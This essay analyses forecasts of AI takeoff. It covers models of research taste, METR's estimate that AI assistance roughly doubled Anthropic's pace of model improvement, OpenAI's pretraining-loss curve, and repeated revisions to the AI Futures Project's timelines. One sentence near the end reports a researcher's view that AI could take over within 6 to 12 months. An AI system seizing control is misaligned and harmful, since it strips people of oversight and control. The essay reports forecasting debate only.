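The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, published a revised model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes research taste as a separate factor. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste gets more value out of each one. As coding improves, computing power for experiments becomes the limit, and further gains in coding matter less and less.

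Most of the fastest takeoffs in the model therefore depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because of better taste alone. A simplified version uses the same equation as before. If the number of experiments is fixed and the value of each grows as $A^c$, the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{c-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $c$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If taste stays fixed, $c$ is zero, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and sustaining a long takeoff requires more chips.

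In the model, AI research taste improves quickly, rising by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). Among people, that is the gap between a median researcher and about the best in 740.

ronbodkin built a related model to see what happens if part of taste improves more slowly. One part is the ability to predict whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at large scale, which researchers can check by running the large experiment. The other is the ability to tell whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. When both improve by three standard deviations a year, the model predicts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. When the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029.

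A 20-month delay is large for a change to one part of one input, but it is smaller than the delay from holding taste fixed, because the first part of taste still improves rapidly and computing power grows by about 180% a year. Splitting taste into these two parts seems sensible because AI systems do much better on TasteVal, where they see a score after each experiment, than at judging untested proposals. But the figure of half a standard deviation is an assumption.

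Davidson and his colleagues have relied more on gains in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance than on capability gains, where AI does something new or does something better. Forethought separates the two and thinks capability gains may have contributed more to AI's usefulness. If so, counting only efficiency would understate how much a better model adds to the loop. In the survey Davidson cites elsewhere, the step from median to best employees was worth a factor of 6, about twice the 3.2 implied by AI 2027. If 6 is right, holding quality at the median would delay takeoff even more than the table above suggests.

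### One company's speedup

Until late 2026, these models rested on little direct evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

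The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

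The report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines greatly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster (0.8 doublings), which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, an effect this large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They all now think that an AI matching the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

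Their methods use different information:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks, extended | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own speedup, extended | Mid-2028 |

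The earliest date depends on a high starting level of taste. In the median run of the full model, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues didn't measure this but inferred it by finding model settings that reproduce the 1.7-fold speedup, so we can't tell from it whether better taste caused the speedup. When they also require the model to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moves later.

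In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In terms of the earlier equation, this extrapolation assumes that the loop is already running and that $\lambda$, or its equivalent for taste, is large enough. A one-off improvement in programming speed could also double the pace of progress without causing further acceleration.

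Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI assistance explains most of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in computing power for experiments. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would have made overall progress 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so some increase seems likely.

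Tadepalli also questions how much AI had sped up the researchers' work. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speedups of as much as 12-fold. A sevenfold speedup in their work would be enough to explain a 1.6-fold increase in overall progress. But he calculates that it would also mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trade-offs, the median answer was 40% of staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to about a 1.3-fold speedup in the work and a 1.10- to 1.12-fold speedup in overall progress.

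These figures also give a rough estimate of how much speed alone would accelerate progress. If a sevenfold speedup of labour multiplies progress by 1.6, and the same power relation holds, a 50-fold speedup multiplies it by about 2.6. That is lower than the factors of 3.5 to 7 in the earlier calculations with scarce computing power. The two aren't directly comparable, because overall progress includes gains from larger training runs, which faster thinking does little to speed up. Still, the comparison shows that a very large gain in thinking speed can produce a much smaller gain in AI progress.

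Another explanation doesn't involve AI assistance. nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, possibly because of the same change. On this view, each company has had one jump, whereas a compounding loop should produce continued acceleration. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in 2026, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. That would be surprising if progress depended mainly on having the best internal AI assistants.

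METR's estimate doesn't separate speed from quality, because faster programming and better choice of experiments would both appear as faster improvement in a company's models. The estimate also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where making many attempts works well. A company could therefore double its pace on these tasks while its AI systems remained bad at judging which new directions were worth trying.

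### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of record. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i)$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text, given the pieces before it. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code.

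In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Measured in perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between), the improvement went from about 2% a year to about 14%.

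The recent pace looks especially fast because it is being compared with a slow period, so it does not show that research became seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made most of its progress in the later stages of training. Over the whole record, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, and the pace since February is about three times that. Mowshowitz also reports worries about a change in how the models divide text into pieces and about the small test sample, though he doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

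gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple account of the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI had also failed to increase the scale of its pretraining during the previous two years, so it had unused computing power to exploit when it solved the problem. On this account, the sudden drop is mostly a backlog of human work. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much of it was a backlog and how much came from AI assistance, but the explanation fits the long flat stretch in the data.

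Pretraining loss comes closer than METR's estimate to measuring the quality of a model's thinking. A model can't lower its loss by making many attempts or by writing out a long chain of reasoning before each prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems.

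Training a model to use longer reasoning can make a large difference. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when broader measures of capability did not. If they are right, a model can make up for weaker prediction by getting more out of a longer chain of reasoning, but only because training has taught it how to use the extra thought.

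A model's loss partly separates the quality of its thinking from the quantity, but it doesn't separate the two in the research that produced the model. A lower loss could come from a brilliant new method, thousands of small improvements found by fast AI agents, or more chips. We would need to know which to tell whether faster thinking can substitute for better thinking.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

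The forecasts have changed often. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027.

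Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives, and the project has also checked its earlier predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. But the changes in the project's forecasts also show how much those forecasts depend on a few uncertain inputs. The December model's biggest shift came from a new way of modelling automation rather than new data about AI. The project originally predicted automated coding from the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to replacing a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that this method had "huge weaknesses".

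Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates without agreeing on one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both were reacting largely to the same METR report, so their agreement that things are speeding up is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. METR's evidence doesn't address Tadepalli's further objection that even AI that is superhuman at AI research might not soon beat experts in other fields, because it would need data that only experience in those fields can supply.

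Taste is among the most influential inputs in these models and among the hardest to measure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its values rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The amount of research still needed is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the human work between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher is 2.3 to 380 years. With the multiplier fixed at 25, that step would take between about a month and 15 years.
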